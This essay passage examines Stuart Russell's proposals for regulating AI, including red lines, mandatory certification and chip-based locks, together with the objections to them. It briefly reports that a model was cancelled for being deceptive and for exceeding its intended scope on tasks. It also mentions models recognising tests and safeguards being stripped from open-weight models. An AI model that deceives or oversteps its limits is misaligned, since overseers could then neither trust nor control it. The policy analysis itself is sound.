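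It is much harder to see how anyone could show that a system is within the limit. Testing this by watching the system run is impractical, because it would take about 300 million trouble-free years to be 95% confident that the annual risk is below one in 100 million. Nuclear engineers can't wait that long either, so they calculate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of parts. If a pump and its backup each fail to start once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000, provided that the failures are independent. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not independent, because the earthquake that cut off the outside power supply also caused the tsunami that disabled most of the emergency generators.

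A large neural network has no list of parts with known failure rates. The assumption that safeguards fail independently would also be weaker than in a power station, because a machine with the ability and a reason to get past one safeguard would try to get past the others. Russell conceded in his Senate testimony that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. His number is a target for such a criterion, and developers still cannot measure whether they have reached it.

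### Red lines

Russell's more practical proposal is a set of "behavioural red lines", specific things that no AI system may do, whatever its purpose. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, he wanted developers to prove before release that a system would not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information relevant to national security or defame real people. A system that crossed a line would have to come off the market at once, and its provider might pay a fine. In 2026 he gave Handelsblatt three examples: replicating without human permission, pretending to be human, and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

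He prefers such rules to a general requirement of safety because he thinks nobody can yet define "safe" for AI. He told Handelsblatt that the definition is fairly simple for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless you want it to. People can use a general-purpose AI system in countless ways, and it can do harm in just as many ways.

Another advantage of red lines over a limit on extinction risk is that inspectors can look for violations. If a model gets through three million test conversations without crossing a line, they can be about 95% confident that it crosses one less than once in a million similar conversations. The restriction to similar conversations is a serious limitation, since users will find situations that the inspectors did not, and a model may recognise a test. Russell asks for proof partly for this reason, but a proof needs a formal definition of the forbidden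 act. Such a definition is feasible for copying a file but harder for defamation, which depends on what is true, what readers will understand and which country's law applies.

The rule on defamation would also have been much more drastic than it sounds. In his July testimony, Russell mentioned that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment case against an American law professor and bribery convictions for an Australian mayor, and wrote that systems that defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". Applied strictly, this rule would have removed ChatGPT, and probably all its competitors, from sale in 2023.

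Russell calls the red lines necessary conditions and does not claim that a system that stays within them is safe. He hopes that having to meet them would force companies to learn how to predict and control their systems. But his own criticism of the EU's AI Act also applies to the red lines. He told Handelsblatt that a regulation is effective only if complying with it necessarily brings the risk down to an acceptable level. The red lines don't meet that standard, because a machine could take control of something vital without ever copying itself or defaming anyone. They are best seen as a first step towards certification.

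### Certification or a slower pace

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies also called for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about that summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the drivers without stopping the race. According to InternetUA, he wanted independent safety evaluators inside the companies, common standards for leading developers in democratic countries, and later an agreement that included authoritarian states. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him. Euronews' *OpenAI разворачивает курс и призывает к обязательным национальным правилам безопасности ИИ* (2026) reported that OpenAI also called for binding national safety rules.

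Russell thought the safety car was the wrong comparison. A new aircraft enters service only when it has passed every test and the government has certified it as airworthy, even if this takes more than a year. He compared Amodei's plan to Boeing bringing out a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. Amodei's slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but it might not be enough. Russell would set the required level of safety and let the work take as long as necessary.

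Russell also acknowledged that he and Amodei partly agreed. Amodei wrote that models that reach a certain level of capability should need certificates showing that they meet particular safety criteria, which Russell considered much the same as his red lines. They still disagree about what happens if a company can't meet the criteria. Russell maintains that humanity is entitled to stop a technology that has become unacceptably dangerous, even after investors have put trillions of dollars into it.

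Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The model was deceptive and more likely than earlier ones to go beyond what it was supposed to do in order to finish a task. According to InternetUA, Russell again criticised Anthropic's plan and called for mandatory state certification before release when The Information interviewed him about the decision in October.

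Certification would make a decision like OpenAI's mandatory. OpenAI did what a regulator would have wanted, but no law seems to have required it to, and a company short of money might have decided otherwise. Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI a fair amount of credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. He added that OpenAI had recently paused the development of other models over similar concerns. Those models were causing alarm before anyone proposed to sell them, so a condition that applies only at release would have come too late to address that alarm.

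### Open-weight models and locks in chips

Certification works best when a company keeps the model on its own computers, because a regulator can order the company to switch it off. It works badly for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. In November 2026 Russell told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that within a year such models could be powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. He said that users could remove the safeguards and get help with biological weapons, and that nobody can contain the software after its release. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises the interview.

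In 2023 Russell had wanted every copy of an open-source system to register itself and to include code that let a regulator shut it down. But anyone who can edit a program can delete that code, so he proposes putting the control into the chips, with a security lock that users can't remove. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, so governments would have far fewer firms to supervise than if they policed software.

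The simplest version, which he described to the Senate, uses a cryptographic signature. An approved developer signs its software with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before running the software. Any change to the software makes the signature invalid, so if someone retrained an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, the chip would not run the modified version. The check would have to cover the network's weights as well as the program that loads them, because one program can run many different networks.

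A signature shows who approved the software, but not whether the approval was sensible. In Russell's more ambitious version, the software comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe, which the chip can check quickly. Computers today run anything they do not recognise as malicious, and he wants "machines that run nothing unless it's known to be safe". Researchers have known how to attach proofs to ordinary programs since the 1990s, but a proof about a large neural network faces the same problems that make "provably beneficial" AI so hard to achieve.

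Either version would take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use have no such lock. If dangerous open-weight models are a year away, as Russell says, the lock will come too late for the first of them. The lock would also give whoever controls the keys much power over what everyone else may compute. Russell has called the change a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

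### The case against certification

Russell agrees that there is no accepted method for certifying these systems, which is where many critics would begin their objection. He told the Senate that engineers had no template for a safe AI design comparable to a standard design for a nuclear power station, and he admitted in a footnote that his own assistance games were far from ready to serve as one. Because nobody knows how to meet the condition, it would in practice ban the release of these systems, at least for a while. Russell answers that companies could end the ban by finding a way to meet the condition.

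A ban would also do harm by delaying AI's benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means many people die of diseases that AI could have cured. Russell replies that many of the promised benefits don't require AGI. His example is protein folding, where specialised programs predicted the shapes of proteins and their creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. The strength of this reply depends on how much general systems could add to medicine beyond what specialised ones can, and neither man has shown how much that is.

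Certification can also fail. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, although the US aviation authority had certified the model. The authority had left much of the checking to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft best. An AI agency would be tempted to do the same, for the reason Russell gave about resources. Aviation authorities could ground the aircraft and require changes after the crashes, but there might be no chance to correct an AI failure of the kind that most concerns Russell.

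Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection because they do not accept Russell's picture of AI. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and rejects treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Nobody certifies electricity as safe for every purpose, but governments do certify kettles and wiring, and on this view they could do the same for medical software and self-driving cars. That works if the danger comes from particular uses, but it would miss a general system that becomes dangerous in a way that no rule about its intended use had anticipated.

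Licensing may also protect the largest companies. If proof of safety costs $100 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue can afford it and a start-up can't. Russell replied in 2023 that licences need not be burdensome, since American restaurants need about ten forms of permission and some 50,000 new ones open every year. But restaurants don't have to solve an open research problem to get permission, as AI developers would to prove their systems safe. His proposal for chips that check proofs is a better answer, because anyone with a valid proof could run their software without asking a licensing authority. Until such proofs are available and cheap, the objection is sound, and large companies have a motive besides safety to support regulation.

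President Trump has called fears of catastrophe fake and objected that restrictions would weaken the United States and help China. On competition, Russell replies that every state wants AI to remain safe and under human control, so agreement should be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. This is too optimistic about verification, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a factory. Companies could not avoid a rule on release by moving abroad as easily as critics suggest, because a foreign developer would need the same certificate to sell its model in the country. But such a rule cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model elsewhere and using it there.

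### Technical conviction or disappointment

Russell's technical view explains the standard he demands. He had wanted machines with provable guarantees since 2014, and he told Handelsblatt that when the first edition of the textbook came out in 1994, he assumed researchers would find such guarantees once the risks became visible. But someone could accept his argument about misspecified objectives and still prefer research grants, or laws that make companies liable for the damage they cause. His case for mandatory certification also depends on his beliefs that dangerous systems may arrive soon and that companies won't hold back on their own.

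In his 2023 testimony, Russell said that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the previous year thought AGI was much closer than they had previously estimated. The companies had just made voluntary commitments to the US government, but for several kinds of unacceptable behaviour they had promised only to "give significant attention" to the problem. He saw no obvious way to fix their language models short of abandoning them as a route to general-purpose AI, and he did not expect that to happen while investors were spending billions of dollars a month on such models.

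Russell had some reason to be disappointed, but by his own account assistance games were not ready for companies to adopt. AssistanceZero, the first program to play a large assistance game well, was still two years away. Alarm at ChatGPT and its successors better explains the timing of his call for regulation. Part of his case for regulation would also have held even if every company had adopted his ideas, because a safer design does not prevent misuse.

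In the abstract of his lecture *How Not to Destroy the World with AI*, Russell still argues that Turing was wrong to think doom inevitable, because people can develop provably beneficial AI. In his Senate testimony, he expected researchers to succeed eventually, after which governments could require such designs. Until then, he wrote, "only regulation and a pervasive culture of safety can prevent serious harm".
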